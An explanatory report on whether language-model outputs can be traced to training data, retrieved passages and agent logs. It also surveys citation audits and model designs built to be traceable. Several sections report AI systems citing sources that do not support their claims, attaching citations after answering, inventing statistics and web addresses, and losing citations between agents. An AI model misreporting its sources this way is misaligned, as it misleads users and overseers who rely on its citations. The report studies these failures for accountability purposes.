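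An extra training step on a finished model differs from deleting a passage before training. If the model has already learned a fact well, training on the passage once more changes little, even if the model first learned the fact from that passage. The result could therefore partly reflect the test method rather than the passage's contribution.

Newer retraining experiments suggest that the effect is real. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, the model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic after the sentences about Warsaw were removed.

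The deleted sentences had clearly made a difference for the facts that only the full model had learned. Yet among the ten sentences ranked most influential for each of these facts, only 19% named both parts, while 66% named just one. This was partly because the method gave too much weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The same methods did better with some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the same construction.

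*Rewriting History* (2025) reports a similar result from retraining on altered data. The models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a simple baseline after the researchers removed the places where the two names occurred together. Learning stopped only when the researchers removed every mention of the names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that a model could still give many facts in Persian when its training data lacked the Persian sentences that contained both names, though it may have carried some over from English.

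Pages that discuss warfarin and bleeding but never mention ibuprofen may therefore have contributed to the clinic's ibuprofen warning. A list of the most influential pages could be accurate but useless to a patient who wants to check the warning.

To find documents that support an answer, it is better to search for support directly. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model to distinguish documents that support an answer from similar ones that don't. It put a correct source in its top ten for 52% of answers, compared with 37% for the best existing search method they tested. They present this task as separate from measuring a document's effect on the model.

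### Reasoning and documents that show how

A model may work out an answer that does not appear in its training data. Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages of training data for their influence on each reply.

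The answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found passages among the 5 million that contained steps of the solution but ranked below the top 500, so a lack of answers in the passages does not fully explain the low figures.

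The influential passages for mathematical questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. One contained a short program that calculates a slope, and another a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. With the larger model, passages like these were among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions. A passage that strongly influenced the reply to one slope question also tended to influence the replies to the others, whereas the replies to most factual questions drew on different passages. Each passage also usually had less influence on a mathematical reply than on a factual one, relative to the information in the reply.

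A maths teacher's page about slopes might therefore contribute a little to thousands of answers without containing any of them. The evidence suggests that influence is diffuse in the sense that each passage contributes little and the same passages help with many questions, but it doesn't show that influence is spread evenly over the training data. With the larger model, the top passages accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, though Ruis and colleagues warn that this could be noise.

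The researchers also searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed a few highly influential passages. They think this is unlikely, partly because the passages they did find were so relevant. The study left out fine-tuning, and its questions were much easier than those current models can solve.

Lee and colleagues have since tested part of this idea by deletion. Their models had to add and then multiply, after seeing only examples that multiplied first and then added. The arithmetic in the training data came in four formats: worked examples, single sums, descriptions in words, and computer code. The researchers removed one format at a time and continued the training:

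| Removed from the training data | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The model needed worked examples, which fits the finding that models learn procedures from seeing them carried out. But the test problems had the same layout as the worked examples, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the layout. Removing code had little effect, but this doesn't show that code is useless, because the worked examples still demonstrated the same procedure. The same problem arises with single pages, where removing one copy has little effect if duplicates remain.

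*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) provides more indirect support, because it shows what a trained model can use rather than what it learned from. Adding strategies and solution plans to a model's prompt generally helped more than adding definitions and formulas.

### What an influence score can certify

An influence score predicts the result of a retraining experiment, so it is most trustworthy when someone can run that experiment. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a small model on 2,000 of its own leaflets. It could score each leaflet's influence on a particular reply, delete the 20 with the highest scores, retrain with the same random seed, and see whether the reply changes. If it does, the clinic has good evidence that those leaflets together contributed to the reply. An auditor with the same files could repeat the test.

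Nobody can routinely measure how much a document from the original training of a large commercial model contributed to an answer. A developer can still compute scores, as Chang and colleagues did for a model with 8 billion parameters, and use them to find documents worth reading when the model makes a strange mistake. The developer would have much less basis for telling the illustrator that her page caused 2% of an answer, because most tests check only whether a method ranks effects correctly, and its estimates of their size can be far off. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same chart as the real effects.

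The order may apply only to one training run. Lee and colleagues ranked the same passages for models trained with different random seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms, and found almost no correlation between the rankings. The illustrator's page could rank near the top for one version of a model and far lower for the next, even if the training data were identical. The effects of whole categories were more stable. A developer could be more confident that worked examples in general helped its model learn arithmetic than that a particular one did.

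A page that contributed to an output can still score low, because duplicates may have taken its place or the model may have learned its contents too well for the method to detect. A high score doesn't prove that the model copied the page or that the page is true. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in these scores could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame. Because the methods need the model's settings and its training data, the illustrator would have to rely on the developer to calculate her score or give someone else the access needed to do so.

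## Can retrieved documents and other run-time inputs be traced?

When a clinic's language model warns a patient about ibuprofen, the clinic can keep an exact copy of the model's full input, because the clinic's own software assembled it. The clinic still has to infer which parts of the input led to a particular sentence, but it can test a passage's influence by running the model again without it, which takes seconds.

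### From the question to the citation

Wallat and colleagues built a typical retrieval system for their 2024 experiment. They cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens. For each question, a keyword search fetched 30 passages, a second program re-ranked them, and the best five went into the model's prompt. A clinic that built its chatbot this way could record nearly every step:

| Step | What happens | What the clinic can know |
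|---|---|---|
| Query | The software turns the patient's question into a search, such as "ibuprofen warfarin knee" | The exact search |
| Search | A keyword search returns 30 passages from the clinic's leaflets | The exact list |
| Ranking | A second program scores the 30 passages and keeps five | The exact scores and order |
| Prompt | The software numbers the five passages and adds the question, the medication list and the hidden instructions | The exact text |
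| Answer | The model writes its reply | The exact text, but only an estimate of which passages shaped each sentence |
| Citation | The model puts a passage number after a sentence | The exact number; anyone can check whether the passage supports the sentence, but not whether the model used it |

The log is small, since five passages of 100 tokens take up only a few kilobytes. It has to include the text of each passage as well as its address, because leaflets and web pages change. Tool results have to be saved for the same reason. If the software reads the medication list on Monday and a doctor corrects it on Tuesday, only a saved copy will show that the list given to the model included the word "warfarin".

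In a system like this, the model can cite only what the software has numbered. If the software numbered only the leaflets, the model could not cite the medication list, which triggered the warning. The clinic could fix this by numbering the list too.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. These documents can help a reader check the answer, but they can't have contributed to it, because the system retrieved them afterwards.

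### Passage numbers and written quotations

*Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) compares two ways of showing a reader the evidence. Anthropic's Claude receives its sources in chunks, each with an identifier, and cites the identifiers of the chunks that support what it writes. With a feature called Citations, the software then copies the text of each cited chunk into the answer word for word, so the model can't misquote the source.

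The French company Pleias makes models that write the quotation themselves, in the same pass as the answer. This is more flexible, because a quotation can begin and end anywhere, but the model may get a word wrong. The model doesn't need to be especially large. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on artificial examples of retrieval from open sources. The paper reports that they beat other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on two standard sets of questions.

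If the leaflet reads "do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed", a model that writes its own quotation might leave out "not", an error that could matter to the clinic's patient. The clinic's software could catch this by searching the saved passage for the quoted words, which is far easier than searching training data. Neither design prevents the model from choosing an irrelevant passage, or from quoting a passage accurately and drawing the wrong conclusion.

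### Deleting one passage at a time

A removal test measures contribution directly. The software deletes part of the prompt and calculates how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence. Suppose the clinic's prompt contains the patient's medication list, a sheet of knee exercises, and a leaflet that warns about ibuprofen and gives the pharmacist's telephone extension. The reply has two sentences, and the table shows invented probabilities for each:

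| Deleted from the prompt | "Ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen, because you take warfarin." | "Our pharmacist on extension 214 can suggest another painkiller." |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 90% |
| Leaflet | 72% | Under 0.1% |
| Medication list | 1% | 88% |
| Exercise sheet | 80% | 90% |

An exact sentence usually has a much lower probability than this, but the comparison works the same way. When testing the second sentence, the software leaves the first in place, so it measures only what the second depends on.

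In one analysis, *ContextCite* counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed the probability by a factor of at least two. By that standard, the medication list is relevant to the warning and the leaflet is not, even though the leaflet states the warning. The leaflet is clearly relevant to the second sentence, because the model could hardly have learned the clinic's extension number in training, whereas it could have learned the warning there.

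Removal tests can also explain mistakes. If the leaflet says that the risk of bleeding nearly doubles and the reply says that it rises tenfold, no passage supports the reply. But deleting the leaflet's line about risk would probably make the model much less likely to produce that reply, which would show that the model had used the line but misstated it.

Testing each part separately takes one extra run per part. To save runs, *ContextCite* deletes a random selection of sentences in each run and fits a formula that gives every sentence a weight. Most weights are at or near zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

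Random deletion also handles duplicates better. If two leaflets gave the pharmacist's extension, about a quarter of the random selections would leave out both. In those cases the probability would fall sharply, so the leaflets would normally share the credit.

However, deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues tested whether removal scores could reveal when a model had already learned a passage in training. They fine-tuned models on a set of cybersecurity documents and wrote 1,987 prompts, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. They then adapted four scoring methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clinic therefore can't use the scores to find out why its leaflet scored low.

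Running 32 tests on every reply would take a lot of computing for a busy service, but running them on one disputed reply would take very little. The tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which a company running its own model has but a clinic renting one may not.

### Citations added after the fact

Even a correct citation may be unfaithful if the model answered from its training and attached the source afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, using the planting test that Khan and Bhuyan later adapted. They copied a short phrase from an answer into another passage and asked the model again. The 57% they reported measures something narrower than the share of citations attached afterwards, though it is often taken as that share.

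The model now cited the other passage in 57% of cases when it had considered that passage relevant but not cited it before, and in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document. These rates cover only answers that repeated the phrase. They show how easily a few words can lead the model to cite a passage, but do not measure how many of its original citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they left out the planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of answers cited these passages somewhere after the planting, but this doesn't show that the planting caused the citations, because every answer cited the passages in the control too.

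They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. On the questions based on Wikipedia, planted words attracted the agents' citations in 7.5% to 18.6% of cases, compared with 9.1% to 14.8% for the original model. This training had not made the citations noticeably more faithful. The experiment could have missed a small difference but would probably have detected one of seven percentage points.

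A citation that stays in place in such a test may still be unfaithful, because the model could have found the right passage by matching words after deciding on its answer. To look for what causes a model to cite, van Dort and Heuss examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other and checked whether the model still preferred to add a citation.

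The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. They apparently reflected the fact that the name also appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the strongest effect. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the decision to cite may be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering.

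When they strengthened the parts of the model involved in that process by 20%, more than 90% of the missing citations were restored and the answers barely changed. A developer might therefore be able to make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources. The experiment tested one small model, mostly on questions about single facts, so larger models may work differently.

### Asking the model what it used

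The clinic could ask the chatbot which passages it relied on, but the reply would also be generated text, and it could be wrong for the same reasons as a citation. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives the clinic more to examine. If those steps mention the medication list, the clinic has a reason to check whether the list influenced the answer, even if the answer cites only the leaflet.

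*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several tests of whether the written steps reflect what determined the answer. In one, researchers cut the steps short or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the steps. In another, they add a hint to the question, such as the user's own guess, and check whether the steps mention the hint when the model follows it.

One study of this second kind found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than similar models without written reasoning. The study used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Other work suggests that the intermediate steps may be more faithful than the final output, though they can still leave out an important factor. It would make sense for the clinic to save the steps with its log and use a removal test to check any claims in them about the medication list.

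### How often AI search products cite their sources

Several audits have tested citations in commercial products. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI Disclosures Project, examined 13,929 answers from 11 models with web search, collected in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. The study found that 4,170 answers (29.9%) had no attribution, slightly below the figure of more than 30% that Hardinges and Bejan cite from it.

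The study counted a citation only if the page also appeared in the model's search log, so an answer with an empty log could not have any. This makes it possible to divide the 4,170 answers into two groups:

| Models | Answers | No pages in the log | Pages in the log but no citation | Median pages visited | Median pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5,272 | 1,242 (24%) | 67 (1%) | 2 | 2 |
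| Google's Gemini | 2,394 | 817 (34%) | 1,381 (58%) | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 6,263 | 120 (2%) | 543 (9%) | 10 | 5 |

Slightly more than half of the uncited answers had no fetched pages in their logs. If the logs were complete, the models wrote those answers from their training, and crediting a source would have required training data attribution, which is much harder. For the other 1,991 answers, the software fetched pages but the answers linked to none of them. Those cases support the critics who say missing attribution is a choice.

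Strauss and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing different products' answers to the same questions. Each extra page visited came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on how the company had set up its search. They count every uncited page in the log as a lack of credit, which probably overstates the problem. Some of those pages may have contained nothing useful, and the study didn't test whether they had contributed to the answers.

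The near-perfect match between pages visited and pages cited for GPT-4o may also be misleading. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log, which suggests that OpenAI had removed some pages from the logs it shared. An outsider can't count the uncited pages if the company deletes them from the record. Strauss and colleagues propose a standard log in which every page keeps the same identifier from search to ranking to citation. They point out that existing software for monitoring AI systems can record this.

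A link can also lead to the wrong page. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave these excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

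According to The Decoder, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Some tools made up web addresses, and others linked to copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between an AI company and a publisher didn't guarantee accurate citations. The test measured whether a tool could identify a quotation, not whether it could cite sources for its own answers.

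*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is the largest of these audits to look at ordinary news questions. The EBU is an association of mostly European public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and evaluated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These problems included giving no sources, citing sources that don't support the answer, and making sourcing claims that nobody can verify.

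Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and that broadcaster's journalists judged the answers. The rates might differ without this request.

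The BBC's own results show signs of improvement since its earlier study, with the share of answers that had a significant problem of any kind falling from 51% to 37%. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the figures from 2025 in July 2026. All three audits tested models that companies have since replaced, and they took place before the UK's attribution rule for Google began to apply.

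### Research agents that summarise summaries

A research agent plans a task, searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. It may read hundreds of pages, too many to fit in one prompt, so developers often split the work among several agents. One summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks such a system which painkillers are suitable for patients on warfarin. According to page 14, drugs like ibuprofen nearly double the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding, and page 22 discusses paracetamol. One agent summarises each page correctly. A second agent combines the summaries into a note saying that painkillers double the risk, citing both pages. The orchestrator then writes that paracetamol doubles the risk and cites page 22, which doesn't contain that claim.

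A complete log would contain both pages as the software fetched them, and every search, summary, note and draft. It would also need to show where stored information came from. If an agent had saved "this patient takes warfarin" a year earlier, a later reader would need to know which record the agent had used. But even a complete log wouldn't directly connect the sentence about paracetamol to the faulty note. Someone would have to work backwards from the sentence, comparing it with the logged texts.

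*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. The method starts from a sentence that its citations don't support and searches the orchestrator's inputs for text that does support it. If the orchestrator copied both the content and its citations properly, the method moves back to the agent that wrote that text, and continues until it finds the mistake or reaches a web page. Another model, GPT-5 mini, makes the comparisons. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences, so the results of the tracing are estimates.

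They applied the method to 20 research tasks on three leading open-source systems. In the first five rows, the table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake:

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of a single page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
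| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| *Claims in the final report that their citations support* | *58.7%* | *28.5%* | *7.1%* |

A mistake could be an invented claim, a claim based on uncited material, a missing citation or an incomplete set of citations. Work on a single page was much more reliable than work that combined several pages. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, mostly because it lost or misplaced citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers could not open.

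TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source. It runs on a smaller model than the other two systems. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they didn't test the systems with the same model.

Commercial agents have done better in some tests, though the measures differ. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes earlier results in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with web search. It also describes a test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

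Longer logs alone won't solve this. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence, since a record of their actions doesn't show which evidence supports which claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods for agents, found no benchmark that tests the whole path from source to answer. The descriptions it reviewed also didn't establish that anyone could detect later changes to a log. This matters if the pharmacist's hospital wants to use the log as evidence against the company that kept it.

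Some of the errors are easy to reduce. Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no significant change in report quality. Instead telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share to 69.6%. With either change, about three claims in ten still lacked a supporting citation.

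## Can a model be built so that its outputs are traceable?

Documents are hard to trace through a language model because training adds their effects together in the same parameters. A 2025 position paper from the non-profit OpenMined, *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, illustrates this with two sums. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 equal 7, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers were added.

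Developers train models this way because it works well, but there are alternatives. Hardinges and Bejan argue that missing attribution is not inevitable, though much of their argument relies on retrieval. Other researchers have changed the model itself. Some train it to name its documents, some move its knowledge into a searchable store, some give each data owner a separate module, and some make it predict through parts that people can interpret. All of these models still have a large shared part, and whatever comes from that part remains hard to trace.

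### Training a model to name its documents

Source-aware training attaches an identifier to each document, so that the model learns the identifier along with the facts. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters this way on 100,000 short documents about invented people. A document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

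When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. This required repeating the identifier after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model had to recite the rest of the document before it could cite unfamiliar cases.

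Each fact appeared in just one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one that had taught it. Real facts, like the ibuprofen warning, appear in thousands. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents and used their titles as identifiers. Adding the titles to the text did little, so they also generated practice material. Some of it asked questions about a named document, and some combined facts from several documents and cited their titles. The table shows how many of the citations were right for a model with 7 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for comparison:

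| Documents | Titles added | Titles and practice | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

GPT-4.1 gave much better answers but had no training in citing these documents. Software also restricted the smaller model to real titles, so it could cite the wrong source but not make one up.

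Huang and colleagues checked whether the cited document supported the answer, but not whether it had contributed to it. They counted a citation as right if the document backed up the statement or, for short questions, if it was the document behind the question. A document that supports an answer should usually also have contributed to it when the documents are invented, because the model could not have seen them before. But about three in four citations for the invented documents were wrong. In a separate test on these documents, the model named the right title 95% of the time when it saw the full text, and 54% when it saw only a question and its own answer.

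A developer can add this ability to an existing model by continuing its training, as both teams did, but the model then learns identifiers only for the documents used in that extra training. The practice material didn't make the model's answers worse in these tests, but it totalled 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as much text as the original documents. At the same ratio, Olmo 3's main training mix would need about 42 trillion tokens of practice material. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia.

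### Keeping knowledge in a searchable store

In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour language model. For every position in a collection of text, it stores a numerical summary of the preceding words together with the word that came next. While the model writes, the software finds the stored contexts most like the current one and mixes their next words with the model's own prediction:

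p(word) = λ × p_store(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

The number λ sets how much weight the store gets. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the model has written "Herons fold their shadows under one grey". The store returns three contexts. Two of them, from the illustrator's page and the copy on the art-sharing site, continue with "wing" and have a weight of 40% each. The third, from a poem, continues with "sky" and has a weight of 20%. The store therefore gives "wing" a probability of 80%, while the model alone gives it 20%. The combined probability of "wing" is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

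The illustrator's page supplied 10 of those 35 percentage points. If the developer deletes it from the store, the other two entries share its weight and the probability of "wing" falls to about 32%. Deleting an entry measures its contribution without retraining, although a duplicate still hides part of the effect. The 15 points from the model itself remain untraceable. They may also come partly from her page, because Khandelwal and colleagues built the store from text the model had trained on.

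A developer can add such a store to an existing model without further training, but it needs an entry for every token. Khandelwal's team used stores of up to about 3 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's main mix would need 5.9 trillion entries. The method improved next-word predictions, but *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) found that it helped much more with recalling facts than with reasoning.

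Google DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, retrieves whole passages and feeds them into the model's inner layers. With 7.5 billion parameters and a store of 2 trillion tokens, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many parameters. OpenMined's position paper cites RETRO and a similar model, Atlas, as evidence that knowledge can move into an outside store without loss of performance. DeepMind also converted existing models to this design with a small amount of extra training. Because RETRO's passages go through many layers of computation, finding out what one passage contributed requires removing it and checking how the output changes, as with ordinary retrieval.

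Removing a page from the store is most effective if the model never trained on it. SILO, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and kept riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a store. The store closed about 90% of the gap in text prediction between SILO and a model trained on a broader collection. More recently, researchers at Cornell trained small "limited memory" models to look facts up in a database. They left the looked-up facts out of the training loss to discourage memorisation. The database entry then supports the fact and, if the model relies on the lookup, also contributes to the answer.

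### A module for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps different owners' data in different parts of the model. Each owner freezes a copy of a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains a new module beside it on their own data. Every module learns to work with the same frozen model, so the developer can later combine the modules without seeing the data. In each layer, a component called a router chooses which modules process each token.

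The researchers simulated seven owners with collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active at a time. They measured the cost of separation on a version with four modules, including the public one:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
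| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained jointly, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained jointly, twice the computation, same data | 51.5 |

The developer can measure an owner's contribution to an answer by switching off the owner's module and asking the same question again. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. The test measures the effect of the owner's data as a whole, so a newspaper could learn that its archive affected an answer but not which article did.

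Shi and colleagues made sure their collections didn't overlap. A real newspaper's stories are also quoted and copied across the public web, and switching off the newspaper's module wouldn't remove what the public model had learned from those quotations and copies. Each module in FlexOlmo also adds about 4 billion parameters, so separate modules for a thousand owners would need about 4 trillion. The illustrator would have to share a module with many other people, so the module's contribution would be a poor guide to hers.

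Developers can add modules to an existing model. Shi and colleagues added two, for mathematics and code, to a partly trained version of OLMo 2. The resulting model scored an average of 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the standard OLMo 2 7B after a similar amount of training, but it took 2.5 times as much computation to run. Adding modules does not separate the data that the original model was already trained on.

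OpenMined proposes what it calls attribution-based control, in which data owners would decide which predictions their data may support and users would decide which sources to rely on. A medical publisher could let a model use its textbooks to answer doctors' questions but not to generate advertisements. The position paper describes a model with a shared section for common knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic, and separate sections for knowledge that belongs to particular sources. It suggests telling the two kinds of knowledge apart with differential privacy, which limits how much any single source can affect what a model learns.

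Despite its title, the paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that models can separate common from source-specific knowledge in this way, that the source-specific part divides cleanly by owner, and that the pieces work together efficiently. It also reports a test on handwritten digits in which differential privacy cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90%. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* likewise presents combining the necessary techniques as a goal.

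### Predicting through interpretable parts

An ordinary model turns its final internal state directly into a score for every possible next token. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first splits that state into a weighted sum of a few "prototypes" and a remainder. Training pulls each prototype towards a cluster of similar contexts in the training data. Each prototype's contribution to each token's score can be calculated exactly. However, a prototype represents a whole cluster, so this doesn't identify the document from which the model learned a fact.

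The prototypes also simplify the calculation behind influence functions, so estimating the influence of training data is about 500 times faster with the same memory. The models had 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and either beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. Developers can add prototypes to an existing model by fine-tuning it, but Ley and colleagues found the clearest structure when they trained the model and prototypes together from the start.

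Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use named concepts instead of prototypes. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has 8 billion parameters. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, covering such things as subject and tone. Steerling-8B splits each token's score into three parts:

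score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The sum is exact, so a user can see how much a concept such as "drug interactions" added to a word's score in the ibuprofen warning. In the version trained to follow instructions, concepts accounted for 89% of the scores. That figure includes the unlabeled concepts that the model formed itself, so the share that a person can readily interpret is smaller.

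The link to training data is weaker. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model that can "trace any token it generates" to its prompt, to concepts and to its training data. In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues explain that they don't estimate the effect of removing a training example, because "the required Hessian inverse is intractable" at their scale. They search for similar training passages instead, and call the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

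For this search, a separate model turned each of about 11 billion training passages into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling-8B writes a passage, the software converts the model's internal state into a list of the same kind and fetches the training passages with the nearest lists. The compressed index takes up 808 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of what a word-for-word index of the same text would need. When the researchers searched for passages already in the index, the right one was in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compression works, but it doesn't show that the search finds the passages behind an answer.

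For the ibuprofen warning, the search might return pages about painkillers and blood thinners. These pages would match the warning in meaning, which is a looser link than matching its wording, so a user would have to read them to see whether they support it. The search doesn't depend on the concepts, so the developer of an ordinary model could build a similar one if it had kept its training data. The concepts are harder to add to an existing model, because Guide Labs trained its model with them from the beginning.

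### How much performance is lost

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. These are the average scores for the models that they tested at both stages:

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
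| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 10% below the average of the other five models before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. The two sets of tests differ, which may explain part of the change. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on scores.

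To isolate the concept module's effect, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it, varying the training computation roughly a thousandfold. They found a small penalty that stayed constant across that range. The module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. They did not train a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so the finding is an extrapolation for larger models.

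Leading commercial models perform far better than all these designs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects where guessing would score 25%, Steerling-8B scored 46.4% before instruction training, and the full FlexOlmo scored 60.4%. OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and has since released stronger models. Most of that gap probably comes from size and training, since the ordinary OLMo 2 7B scored only 63.7%. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, compared with more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra. A developer considering one of these designs for a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would have to estimate the loss in performance from results on much smaller models.

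## Can outsiders check what a company says about its data?

Suppose the illustrator's website also has sixty short essays about birds, and a developer tells her that it never trained a model on them. To contradict the developer, she would need evidence from the model's behaviour, from records of its training, or from a court. Statistical tests on a model can rarely establish whether it was trained on a single essay, but they can work for a whole collection if she has the right texts to compare it with. In the court cases described below, the decisive evidence was documents, admissions and copied output.

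### Three gaps in disclosure rules

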